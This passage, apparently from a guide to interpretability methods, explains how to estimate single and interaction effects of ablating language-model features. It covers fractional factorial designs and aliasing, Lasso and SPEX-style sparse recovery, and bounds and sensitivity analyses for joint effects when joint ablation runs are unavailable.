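When there are only a few features but each outcome takes a lot of resources to measure, the researcher can use a fractional factorial design, which is a balanced selection of the possible combinations. With five features, the researcher can assign +1 to each feature left alone and −1 to each one ablated, then run the 16 combinations whose five values multiply to +1. These are the untouched model, all ten ablations of two features and all five ablations of four.

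Every run then contributes to every estimate. To find the effect of feature 1, the researcher compares the average of the eight runs that keep it with the average of the eight that ablate it. Running the untouched model, five single ablations and ten pairs also takes 16 runs, but each single effect is then estimated from two runs and each interaction from four. If all outcomes are equally noisy, the factorial estimates have one eighth of the variance for single effects and one quarter for interactions. However, they average over which other features are ablated, so they don't measure effects in the intact model.

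This design makes some effects indistinguishable, which statisticians call aliasing. In all 16 runs, the product of the values for features 1 and 2 equals the product for features 3, 4 and 5. An apparent interaction between features 1 and 2 could therefore be a three-way interaction among the others. Similarly, each single effect is mixed with the four-way interaction among the other four features. The design works well if these higher-order interactions are small.

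*Do Frontier Model Ingredients Add Up?* (Sengupta, 2026) used such a design to test five changes to the architecture and training of a small language model, with a set of 16 combinations that excludes the unchanged baseline. Most of the gains were additive, with small interactions. One change, a gate on the attention output, improved the loss by 0.019 when added alone to the baseline, but its average effect over the 16 combinations was close to zero. Sengupta trained each combination twice, which measured chance variation in the results but could not separate the aliased effects.

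A smaller selection of runs can make it impossible to tell some pairwise interactions apart. *Auto-Configuring Scientific Simulators with Lightweight Coding-Agent Adapters* (2026) tests eight of the 16 possible combinations of four aids for a coding agent. This design separates single effects from pairwise interactions, but it can't separate the interaction of any two aids from that of the other two. The eight runs did not include the combination predicted to be best from the single effects, so the experimenters ran it as well.

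### A few strong effects among many features

With hundreds of features, a researcher can save runs only by assuming that most effects are close to zero. In *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models*, Bair, Xu and colleagues (2026) removed random subsets of attention heads, scored each altered model on a benchmark and fitted an additive model with the Lasso, a form of regression that sets small coefficients to zero. They identified the heads that matter for a task about as well as a search that removes one head at a time, with up to 50 times fewer evaluations. The results were more stable when each head was removed in about the same number of runs.

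Their method treats interactions as noise, so it finds candidates for a joint ablation but doesn't reliably predict the size of the joint effect. They measured that effect directly and found that removing as few as five of the selected heads lowered performance on the target task by up to 60%.

The same idea can recover interactions if the regression includes a term for each pair. Erramilli built an artificial system of 64 components with 2,080 possible single and pairwise effects, only four of which were nonzero. Between 64 and 72 joint runs were enough to find the interacting pairs and predict new combinations, whereas testing every pair would have taken 2,016. Real networks may have many more weak interactions, which would require more runs.

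Listing every possible interaction becomes impractical beyond pairs. One hundred features have 79 million subsets of five or fewer. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler et al., 2025) avoids listing them by choosing combinations of ablations whose results give sums over groups of interactions. If only one interaction in a group is large, changing the combinations in a planned way flips the sign of the sum in a pattern that identifies the features involved. SPEX decodes this pattern with an error-correcting code, a method for recovering a message from a noisy signal. For 100 features, it needs about 20,000 runs.

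SPEX measures interactions averaged over backgrounds, which also limits noise because the average uses all the runs. The interaction of five features in the intact model is calculated by adding and subtracting 32 outputs, so it has 32 times the variance of one output. Limiting noise matters for sampled outcomes such as agent tasks, but much less for a deterministic logit on a fixed prompt.

ProxySPEX (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) predicts as accurately as SPEX with about a tenth as many runs. It fits a collection of decision trees to the results of ablating random combinations of features, then reads the interactions off the trees. This works if interactions among many features tend to contain interactions among fewer of them, so that a tree can find one feature first and then the features that modify its effect.

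A pair of backups has this structure, because each feature has a sizeable effect when averaged over backgrounds. An output that is 1 when exactly one of two features is present lacks it, because each feature's average effect is zero and so can't guide the tree. Large groups of copies are also hard to find, as with an additive fit.

Most tests of SPEX and ProxySPEX removed words, sentences or image patches from the input instead of internal components. In one exception, Butler and colleagues removed attention heads from groups of three adjacent layers in Llama-3.1 8B. The model answered history questions more accurately without the heads selected by ProxySPEX than without those selected by the Lasso. Interactions accounted for more of the variation in accuracy in deeper layers. SAE features usually show the opposite trend, but this experiment measured accuracy and removed heads.

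### When no joint run is possible

Without any joint runs or assumptions about the equations, the researcher can give a range for the joint effect if the output is bounded. Suppose the output is 1 if the model mentions Paris and 0 otherwise, and that it averages 0.30 over 10,000 prompts. The average under joint ablation must lie between 0 and 1, so the joint effect lies between −0.30 and +0.70, which is the narrowest range that follows from the output's bounds alone.

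Recorded feature activations considerably narrow the range of possible joint effects. If ablating one feature leaves the other at zero at every edited position, that single run gives the joint result for that prompt. For two features in the same layer, the joint result is unknown only on prompts where both fire.

Suppose both features fire on 200 of the 10,000 prompts, and the model mentions Paris on 90% of those. Suppose also that the other 9,800 prompts contribute −0.010 to the average joint effect. Then:

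- lowest possible joint effect: −0.010 − 0.02 × 0.9 = −0.028
- highest possible joint effect: −0.010 + 0.02 × 0.1 = −0.008

The researcher now knows, without running the joint ablation, that it makes the model mention Paris less often. But on the 200 prompts where both features fire, the effect could still be anywhere from −0.9 to +0.1.

We can also narrow that range by assuming that removing a feature never makes the model more likely to mention Paris. The joint output then can't exceed either single-ablation output. If the single-ablation outputs average 0.7 and 0.8 on the 200 prompts, the joint effect on those prompts lies between −0.9 and −0.2. The assumption would be wrong for components such as the negative name movers, whose removal raises the correct name's score.

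Logits have no natural limits, so the researcher needs a sensitivity analysis to find how large an interaction would have to be to change the conclusion. If two single effects add up to −0.8 and the claim is that joint ablation lowers the logit difference by at least 0.5, the claim holds for any interaction up to +0.3. Readers can compare this threshold with interactions measured in similar components.

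For edits at one layer, a limit on the output's curvature also limits the interaction between edits. If the second derivative in every direction is at most L in size, two edits of length 5 have an interaction of at most 25·L. With L = 0.01, the sum of the two single-feature effects is off by at most 0.25. For sixteen such edits, the limits for all 120 pairs add up to 30, which is too wide to be useful. L is also an assumption, since the curvature measured at the original activation may differ from the curvature further along the edit. The researcher should therefore report the value of L at which the conclusion would fail.
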